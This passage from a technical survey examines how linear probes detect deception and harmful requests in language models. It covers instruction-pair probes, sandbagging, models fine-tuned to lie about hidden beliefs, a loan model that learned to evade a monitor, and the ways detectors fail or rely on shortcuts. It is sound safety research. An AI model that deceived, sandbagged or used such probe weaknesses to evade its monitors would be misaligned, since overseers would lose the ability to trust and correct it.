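The post suggests format as a possible cause, since the role-play data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. But a format shared by all the sandbagging examples can't by itself reverse how a probe ranks them. A reversal requires a feature that is more common in deceptive replies in one dataset and in honest replies in the other, and the post doesn't identify one. When trained on the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probes separated honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly, which suggests that those data contain an easy cue. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* likewise reports that the directions a deception probe weights most heavily appear to encode surface features of its training source.

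These results do not refute Apollo's, because Apollo's probe used instruction pairs and a much larger model. That 70B model had also written all the replies. The smaller models only read them, so their activations might show little sign of an intent to deceive.

### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of true facts, the layer and the selection of tokens. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

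| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Selection of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The percentages depend on which options the researchers compared. On Gemma, for example, they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, and the layer might have mattered more if they had included the earliest ones. Still, the instruction pair dominates by a large margin in both models.

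They next tried to improve the probes by changing the instructions. A language model wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and also reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The researchers tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table shows the AUROC for the default pair and the best type-specific pair on five of them. The MASK datasets come from the honesty benchmark mentioned earlier, which pressures models to contradict what they say in neutral conditions.

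| Test data | Default pair | Best type-specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (explicit instructions to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

On the MASK questions about known facts, the default probe ranked honest replies above deceptive ones more often than not. The best instruction pair for these questions described lying under pressure, and the best one for sandbagging described concealment. The default pair's AUROC averaged 0.689 over all ten datasets. The best single pair, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

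This last figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test labels to choose the pairs, and the best of many probes owes part of its score to luck. But luck does not explain the whole gain. The best of the 16 probes on one half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

To find out whether a developer could choose the right instruction pair in advance, the researchers generated a test set for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe beat the default probe on 12 of these sets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with three expected by chance. These tests favour instruction-based probes, because the deceptive replies came from prompts telling the model to practise the type of deception being tested. The prompts were worded differently from the training instructions, but a probe could still do well by detecting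 such instructions rather than the deception itself.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are several kinds of deception. They argue that a probe learns a particular kind of deceptive intent from its instructions, so a company should decide which kind worries it most and train a probe for that. As evidence, they cite the small effect of changing the facts, which alters the content of the replies but not the intent. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers some independent support for the idea of several kinds, reporting that truth probes transferred well across most domains but failed on sycophantic lying.

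Another possible explanation is that each instruction pair introduces its own shortcut. An instruction to bluff differs from one to conceal in vocabulary, tone and imagined setting as well as intent. A probe that learned any of these features would also perform best on test scenarios that resemble its instructions. The small effect of the facts does not favour either explanation, because each fact appears once under each instruction. Its content therefore largely cancels between the two classes, whatever the probe learns from the instructions.

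The correlations between the probes' scores partly support both explanations. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85. If each probe relied on the vocabulary of its own instructions, such different instructions would be less likely to produce similar rankings, so these six probes probably share a feature. That feature could be deceptive intent or something else that all the instructions have in common, such as a mention of dishonesty. Deciding between the explanations would require several wordings for each type of deception and test data in which type and wording vary independently.

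### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu's game, introduced at the beginning, shows how a probe can score below chance when the information it was meant to find is still in the activations. An AUROC as low as 0.374 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model hides its deception or represents it in reverse.

The model should tell an ally the secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, which the prompt randomly assigns to 0 and 1 each round. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

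| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the two label columns are identical, which is perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the columns are opposites, so every rival trial is a conflict case. If the probe ranks a pair of rival trials correctly for one label, it ranks them wrongly for the other, and a tie counts as one half for both. The two AUROCs therefore add up to one, as with the harmful questions. This holds for any model and any layer, since it follows from the labels alone. Which AUROC is high depends on which feature the probe learned from the ally trials.

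Because the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals in every test round, the ally-trained probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Both figures are averages over three training runs at the final layer. In earlier layers, the same kind of probe still ranked rival trials by the true bit, and the ranking reversed only in the later layers, where the network prepares its answer.

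A probe trained on ally and rival trials together reached 1.000 in all three runs. To do this, it needed a feature that encodes the true bit separately, because no linear combination of the prescribed answer and the asker's role can classify all four cases. Let the answer be a = ±1 and the role be r = +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, so the true bit is ar. A linear score αa + βr + c would have to be positive for (a, r) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding these two scores gives 2c > 0. It would also have to be negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which gives 2c < 0, a contradiction. Jayabahu compares this to Bürger and colleagues' analysis of negation, where training on both affirmative and negated statements isolates the general truth direction.

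The ally-trained probe does not always reverse. Reward training taught two other models to tell allies the truth but give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. The probe did reverse almost completely, to an AUROC of 0.015, on a Gemma-2-9B model that was instructed to deceive rivals but had no reward training. A reversal is therefore not a sign that training taught the model to hide the truth.

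The mixed probe had a larger training set, and its comparison has two other limits. The mixed probe needs rival trials with known true bits, which a developer won't have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Jayabahu also did not keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so the published results show that it works on new rival trials but not that it also works on new ally trials.

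The most important limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. The mixed probe may be reading a copy of the prompt the network kept, which is much easier than detecting what a model believes. A mixed probe could also recover a bit that the model had to infer, as described earlier. But three attempts at reward training all failed to produce a model that told allies the truth and lied to rivals about an inferred bit, so the main result remains untested for inferred bits. Jayabahu also does not claim that the same ambiguity caused the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found.

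### Refitting the probe for each prompt

Training a new probe for each condition also makes differences in AUROC ambiguous, because either the model's activations or the probes may have changed. Jayabahu demonstrated this with a simpler version of the game, in which Llama-3.1-8B answered with the digit itself. Jayabahu kept the model's weights fixed and varied the wording and force of the instruction to deceive rivals.

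Jayabahu trained one probe on a reference prompt and applied it unchanged to the 14 other prompt variants, where its AUROCs were between 0.875 and 1.000. Refitted probes, each trained on the ally trials of one variant, had AUROCs on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. Without the first probe's results, this wider range might suggest that some instructions make the model invert its representation of the truth.

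The refitted and frozen probes differed most on one variant, where they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual in-distribution test could not have shown which one would fail. Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores. On two variants where the model lied to rivals about 80% of the time, the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

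Frozen probes can also fail. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes trained on the stated bit to the inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on Gemma-2-9B, although refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether one direction keeps its meaning across conditions, while a refitted probe tests whether the information is decodable in each condition, provided its training labels identify the right concept.

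This distinction also affects how to interpret the 70.6% figure. Natarajan and colleagues trained a new probe for each instruction pair and scored the probes on fixed test data, so, as Jayabahu points out, the variance they measured comes from differences between the probes. It shows that the training instructions matter a great deal, but it does not measure how differently the model represents various kinds of deception.

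### Being told to lie and lying

Jayabahu also calculated how well an instruction serves as a label for lying when the model writes its own answers. Suppose each question appears once with each instruction, and consider only those questions where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. Let d_H be the share of false answers under the honest instruction and d_D the share under the deceptive one. The instruction and the lie agree when the model tells the truth under the honest instruction or lies under the deceptive one, so the rate of agreement is

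½[(1 − d_H) + d_D]

In the game, Llama-3.1-8B gave false answers 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one. Labels based on the instruction therefore matched labels based on the answer's truth in ½(0.882 + 0.688), or 78.5%, of cases. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so its two sets of labels were identical. Instruction labels are cleaner when a model follows instructions more reliably, but when the two sets are identical, the training data can't show whether a probe detects the lie or the instruction.

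Jayabahu then applied the instruction-pair method to the game with inserted replies that did not mention the bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still identified the instruction with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when the test used unfamiliar rounds and wordings. A high score on instruction pairs is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies.

In another test, the model wrote its own answers, and Jayabahu looked only at rival trials with the deceptive instruction. Since the instruction no longer varied, a probe could succeed only by distinguishing lies from answers where the model disobeyed and told the truth. Jayabahu held out each of five instruction wordings in turn, and two of them had enough lies and truthful answers. The AUROCs for those two at the final layer were 0.607 and 0.080.

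Probes did not reliably detect even the instruction when its wording changed. Probes trained on four wordings and tested on the fifth had AUROCs between 0.404 and 1.000, depending on the wording and the layer. All five wordings asked for the same behaviour, so this variation can't come from different types of deception. It supports the view that instruction pairs introduce their own shortcuts, though the evidence is limited to short answers in an artificial game.

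### Deception without an instruction

Developers mostly want to catch models that deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared this spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and a relevant fact, and the user asked a question about it. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the reply was honest.

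The table shows how well the probes transferred. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception did almost as well when tested on instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed deception transferred less well to spontaneous deception. The result in the last row is also the best from several choices of token. Luikham trained probes to distinguish honest replies, fabrications and omissions. When tested on spontaneous replies, the probes trained on instructed data recognised 99.5% of the honest replies but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

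A shortcut could explain this asymmetry. In the instructed data, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. In the spontaneous data, every prompt contains an incentive to deceive, so the probe has to use some other difference. Probes trained and tested at the end of the spontaneous prompts, before the reply began, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.530, which confirms that the prompts alone contained little information about whether the reply would be deceptive. Luikham offers related explanations, including that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces and that its noisier labels may have made probes rely less on features of the setting.

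The two kinds of deception seem to have something in common. The cosine similarity between their directions, measured over the replies, was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. This overlap could represent deception itself or a correlate that appears in both settings, such as evasive wording. The study covers one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios.

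Instruction-based probes did much worse on models fine-tuned to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested Apollo's method and three other lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the lies, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then fine-tuned 13 models to deny a behaviour or piece of knowledge that they discussed in their written reasoning. On these models, Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

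Apollo's probe also failed on one family of these lies when a prompt induced them, so fine-tuning was not the only cause of its failures. In this family, the model conceals what it knows about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues also built a probe that reads the model's activations after the follow-up question "did you lie?". That probe worked well on the prompted version but deteriorated after fine-tuning, when its median balanced accuracy across the 13 models was 0.65.

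## How to build held-out tests that expose a shortcut

The probes in the preceding sections did well on in-distribution tests but failed once someone separated the target concept from the features that usually occur with it. A developer can run this kind of test before relying on a probe. The developer lists the features that could explain the labels, measures how well each one predicts the labels, crosses each feature with the concept, writes texts for the missing combinations and checks those texts for artefacts. The developer runs the probe only after these steps, with its weights and threshold already fixed.

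### Listing and measuring the suspects

The list of possible shortcuts starts with who wrote each class of examples, for what purpose, in what format and with what tools. In the invented dataset of harmful questions and harmless commands, the classes differ in source and grammar, and probably also in length, tone and topic. If the probe runs on a model's own replies, the list should also include the system prompt, how likely the reply was, and whether the reply follows the instructions.

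A surface baseline then measures how well a feature predicts the label without any activations. For length, the developer ranks the examples by number of characters and calculates the AUROC. For vocabulary, the developer trains a classifier on word counts. For source, the baseline gives each example the more common label in its dataset. For example, the benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* combines 17 datasets of prompts, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely benign. Based on the published counts, the source baseline would classify about 90% of the 105,034 prompts correctly. A linear classifier could also identify the dataset from the activations 89% of the time, so a probe could use this shortcut too.

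As with Noël's word classifier, a high baseline score doesn't prove that the probe uses the same feature. A low score rules out only the features the baseline measures, so a word-count baseline can't rule out reliance on word order. The false-positive probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on images offer a comparison that doesn't require a list of suspected shortcuts, because they learn from the original probe's false positives.

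### Building the conflict cases

Crossing a two-valued shortcut with the concept gives four cells, as in Devbunova's study of prompt format. Crossing k such shortcuts with the concept and with each other gives 2^(k+1) cells, so five shortcuts need 64 cells, or 3,840 examples at 60 per cell. Crossing each shortcut with the concept separately, while keeping the others balanced, takes fewer examples. The five shortcuts then need only ten conflict cells, or 600 conflict cases, but this design can miss a probe that relies on a combination of features. Each cell should also draw on several sources, or the source will reveal which cell an example belongs to.

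The conflict cells, where the concept and the shortcut disagree, are usually almost empty, so the developer has to add examples. A minimal edit to an existing example can change either the concept or the shortcut while keeping the other. Suppose the concept is harmfulness and the shortcut is question form. "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" can become "How do I pick my own lock?", which is a harmless question, or "Explain how to pick my neighbour's lock", which is a harmful command. If no small edit works, the developer or a language model has to rewrite the text.

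Rewriting can leave traces, such as the odd word choices in the "cleaned" harmful requests described earlier. The developer can rewrite the examples in all four cells the same way, so that a rewritten style no longer predicts the label, and then rerun the surface baselines on the new data. Someone also has to read the conflict cases and confirm their labels, because a few mistakes can noticeably change the measured accuracy in a small cell. Three wrong labels among 50 conflict cases lower a perfect probe's measured accuracy to 94%.

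*PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of ways to combine activations across tokens, checks for leftover vocabulary by masking the tokens most strongly associated with a confounding concept and scoring the probe again. A large drop in score would mean the probe had relied on those tokens, but none of the benchmark's concepts showed a systematic large drop. Masking can only detect shortcuts that depend on particular words.

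### Fixing the probe and reporting every cell

The developer should choose the weights, layer, tokens and threshold before looking at the conflict cases. Otherwise the developer is partly using the test data to select the probe, as researchers did when they picked the best of 80 layers.

Thresholds are easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research meant to set their deception probe's threshold so that it would flag 1% of ordinary replies. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. When Cooney and colleagues calibrated the threshold on whole replies instead, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play replies, down from 96%. The error doesn't affect Apollo's published AUROCs.

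Suppose a developer has 1,000 requests, and harmfulness and question form agree in 950 of them. The table compares a probe that responds only to question form with a sound probe that is 90% accurate in every cell.

| Cell | Examples | Shortcut probe correct | Sound probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 480 | 480 | 432 |
| Harmless commands | 470 | 470 | 423 |
| Harmful commands | 20 | 0 | 18 |
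| Harmless questions | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 900 (90%) |

The shortcut probe has the higher overall accuracy, although it gets all 50 conflict cases wrong. It also has the higher AUROC (0.95 versus 0.90 if both probes output only yes or no). A probe that blends the two features and gets 99% of the agreeing cases and 40% of the conflict cases right would score about 96% overall, more than either probe in the table.

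Changing the mixture of cells in the test set shows whether a probe relies on the shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests classifiers on the original data, on a balanced set where label and confounder are uncorrelated, and on an inverted set where 95% of the images have label-confounder combinations that were rare in training. On sets like these, the shortcut probe in the example would score 95%, 50% and 5%, while the sound probe would score 90% on all three.

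Fifty conflict cases give only a rough estimate, even if the probe makes no errors on them. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no errors in 50 cases, the error rate could still be 6%. With no errors in the 20 harmful commands, it could be about 15%, and bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 300 cases. To be 95% confident about both conflict cells at once, the developer can use 3.7/n for each. The sound probe's five errors in 50 cases put its upper bound just under 20%. All of this assumes independent cases. Ten rewrites each of five requests tell the developer less than 50 separate requests, since a probe that gets one rewrite wrong will often get the others wrong too.

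An average over many cells can also hide a low score in one of them. The Llama-3.1-8B probes in *When Benchmarks Lie* correctly classified 81.8% of prompts from datasets held out of training. They were right about 99.6% of the harmless prompts in Dolly but caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The datasets on which probes do badly also vary by model. On the InjecAgent dataset, probes caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. The lowest score among many small cells is partly due to chance, so the cell's size belongs in the report next to its score.

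### Control tasks

Conflict cases test what a probe has learned from the activations. Control tasks address an older concern, that the probe learned the task by itself and the activations contributed little. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

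| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network could have reached much of its score by memorising words. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage may come from how easily a probe can identify the word from that layer.

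A shortcut passes this test easily. A probe that has learned question form scores perfectly on the harmful requests and poorly on random labels, so its selectivity is high. Two papers also question what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorising and looks little like language, because each word keeps the same random tag in every context, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on the control task. Its own method, which prompts a language model to do the tagging, got 74% of random tags right. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite.

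A control task is more useful if the developer designs it around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. For one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that used only position would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

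The same shuffling would work for length or topic, provided the labels vary within each group. Under perfect aliasing, each group has only one label. If every question is harmful, for example, shuffling the labels among the questions changes nothing, so selectivity is zero whatever the probe has learned.

### Left-out datasets, minimal pairs and planted distractors

Leaving out one dataset at a time can expose any shortcut specific to a single source, even one nobody has identified. Across the four models in *When Benchmarks Lie*, the AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower on left-out datasets than in ordinary cross-validation. Some of this gap may arise because the paper pools scores from separately trained probes, which may not be on the same scale. More seriously, the test misses shortcuts that the datasets have in common, and the paper warns that the test understates the problem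 when datasets share a methodology.

Minimal pairs hold almost everything constant, including features nobody listed. A probe that reliably ranks the two halves of each pair can't be using their topic or source. It may still rely on the edit itself, such as the words "my own" in the lock example, so a test set needs many different edits. Pairs also tend to cover a narrow range of situations, and a probe that passes may fail on longer or messier text.

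Planted distractors, such as the random words and the opinions attributed to Alice in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, give the clearest evidence of cause and effect. The developer assigns them at random, so a systematic change in the probe's answers must come from the distractor. But the result applies only to that distractor. For example, unsupervised methods that were fairly robust to added punctuation still tracked political leaning, a naturally occurring feature of another dataset.

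### GENIES and its successors

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, assembled an early collection of such tests. They studied reward models, which judge how well responses follow an instruction by comparing two at a time, and built 69 pairs of training and test sets. In some pairs, the two sets are very different, such as Python problems and questions on US history. Other pairs are designed so that a shortcut that works in training fails in testing. In one, the better response is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in testing.

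The reward models did much better on the distant pairs than on the traps. A LLaMA-30B model trained on Python problems was 84% accurate on US history. But models trained on ordinary instructions often scored a disobedient response higher when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Larger models did better on the distant pairs but, on average, not on the traps. A held-out distribution can therefore be very different from the training data and still be an easy test.

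Clymer and colleagues also compared the models' choices with a rule that picks whichever response is more probable as text. The LLaMA-30B models' choices matched this rule on 70% of the test examples and the correct answer on 66%. The models may not have learned the rule from their training data, though, because the rule's accuracy on that data only weakly predicted how closely their later mistakes matched it.

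The final benchmark contains 15 of the hardest pairs. Clymer and colleagues tried seven methods on it, several of which read a direction from the activations as a linear probe does. The best, a difference-in-means method, was close to or below chance on six pairs. Standard fine-tuning generalised less well, although it was more accurate when training and test data came from the same distribution (94% against 86%).

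GENIES also separates a method's failures from the model's limitations. It divides a classifier's accuracy on the test distribution by the accuracy of a classifier trained on that distribution. If these are 60% and 80%, the first classifier has achieved 75% of what seems possible. For a probe, the divisor would be the accuracy of a probe refitted on the test distribution. That accuracy can also depend on a shortcut, so for some tests Clymer and colleagues calculated it after removing known cues from the data. A person who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average, but with only 61% in a dataset whose labels show which forum comment got more upvotes.

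More recent tests target activation probes directly. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave half the answers as an ordinary assistant and half while playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Because the system prompt predicts the label perfectly in these data, the researchers also placed both the ordinary and the in-character answers after the character's system prompt, so that a probe could no longer succeed by detecting the prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed.

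This step removes one cue and reverses others. When a model is told to play a flat-earther, a true answer is improbable, contradicts the character's beliefs and disobeys the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues built three sets of conflict cases to find out which of these cues the probes tracked.

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes the false answer more probable.
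- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express this belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false one, "[11]", obeys it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The likelihood test doesn't fully isolate its target, because the false answer is also the one the scoring rule rewards. A probe that tracks the answer the prompt calls for might fail for that reason. A test like the third one should also vary the requested format, or the shape of the brackets becomes a shortcut. The researchers' new probe passed all three tests, but its training data included true answers that conflict with an instruction, so the compliance test resembled cases it had been trained on.

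### When nobody is sure of the label

Conflict cases require someone to know the right label. People can usually agree on whether a request is harmful or a statement is true, but deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

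Strategy can be hard to tell from reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without any plan, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playing in the garden, without thinking about what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to fool the monitor or simply acquired a habit.

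Role-play is another difficulty. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a Secret Service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, beginning "I snap to attention". When Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, all but Gemma judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question itself may have led the models to treat the prompts as tests. Still, a model that treats a prompt as fiction may not intend to deceive anyone. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. The deception probes in the previous section were tested on both MASK and this scenario.

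A wrong answer can also be a clumsy way of following instructions. In an early version of the Harm Pressure dataset, prompts contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a warning that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon, and an instruction to answer with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

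Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may change the model's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen is an honest mistake.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but insufficient.

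- **Detecting known falsehoods instead of deception.** Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still need to know what the model believes and how to treat fiction.
- **Taking labels from the model's written reasoning.** An openly stated plan to deceive is good evidence. But these labels count silent deception as honest, so they can't show whether a detector responds to deception or only to talk of deception.
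- **Fine-tuning a belief into the model.** Researchers then have to verify that the model holds the belief, which is the original problem again.
- **Studying deception in realistic tasks.** Actions can reveal beliefs better than words, but there are more possible explanations for what the model did.
- **Hoping that detectors trained on simple cases generalise.** They might, but nobody could confirm it without reliable examples of the complex case.

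Realistic examples have begun to appear. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute that AI socially engineered real people to advance its objectives. But by the 3/n rule, even a detector that makes no mistakes must be tested on about 60 correctly labelled cases to rule out an error rate above 5%.

Most researchers have settled for the first workaround. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, counted a false answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. They also invented facts about fictional people and put the right answer in the prompt, so that any other answer had to be a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues ask the ordinary assistant each question five times and count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the assistant's answer, even when the character being played would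 agree with the statement. This makes the labels easy to check, but it treats role-play as lying.

### Models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues wanted stronger evidence of belief. They reviewed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive or conceal something, and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. Even before such training, the popular base model Llama 3.3 70B gave unreliable answers about its goals. It wrongly answered yes to four of 22 yes-or-no questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

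Existing labels also contained many errors. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's replies in Harm Pressure, and the second model disagreed with the key on 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If the correct label were the opposite one in each of these cases, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only 76.5%, the average of 66% and 87%.

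For the 13 models they fine-tuned themselves, they discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They then tested whether the belief carried over to unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model with the hidden belief that the user is a woman should use feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. Models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks on average when based on Qwen 3.5 27B, and in 78% when based on Qwen 3.6 27B. Models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. The beliefs therefore carried over to tasks outside the training data, although these models may still have learned habits that only resemble lying.

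The table compares four detectors on prompted lies and on these models' trained lies. The follow-up probe reads the activation at the answer to "did you lie?". The unrelated-questions detector, adapted from Pacchiardi and colleagues' method, uses the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. The judge is a language model that reads the written reasoning and the reply.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
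|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Judge | not given | 0.82 | not given | not given |

Both activation probes became much less accurate, but with AUROCs of 0.75, they still usually ranked lies above honest replies. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the thresholds, which the researchers had set on ordinary replies.

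The unrelated-questions detector gives reason for caution about held-out tests in general, even varied ones. In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the original detector on GPT-3.5's lies about factual questions. Without retraining, it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, on sycophantic answers and on lies in sales conversations. Few detectors had passed such varied tests, but the adapted version did no better than guessing on the verified lies.

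The comparison favours the judge because the judge reads the model's written reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues kept only lies whose reasoning reveals the belief. They also point out that their test can contain only lies that some method already catches, since researchers have to detect a lie in some way to prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says. The probes' scores may still overstate how well they detect silent lies, because a belief that the model has just spelled out in its reasoning should be easier to find in its activations than one it never mentions.

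### Shortcuts that nobody listed

Each of these tests exposes only shortcuts that someone thought of or that the data happen to break. Data from real use can reveal a weakness that nobody anticipated. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, using 29 datasets, and then added about three characters of ordinary typing errors to each test prompt. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting only AUROC would have hidden the problem.

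Typos didn't predict the label in training, so they are not a shortcut. The probe failed because it read the activation at the end of the message, and a typo strongly changes the activations at its own position. Most of the effect is gone about ten tokens later. When David and colleagues appended a short fixed text to each message and placed the probe there, the loss from typos shrank from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Leaving out whole datasets had lowered the AUROC of their probes much further, to between 0.81 and 0.92, but would not have identified typos as a problem.

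In a sample of real traffic, a shortcut may still predict the label, and if the probe fails, the developer still has to work out why. Harmful requests are also rare, so a random sample may contain too few to fill even one conflict cell.

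## What a repaired or failed probe shows about the model

When a probe fails on new data, either the model does not encode the concept there or the probe missed it. Researchers usually train a second probe on the new data to find out which. If it works, they conclude that the activations contained the concept all along and that the first probe had learned the wrong direction. This is often plausible, but the second probe may also rely on a shortcut.

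### Choosing the components that transfer

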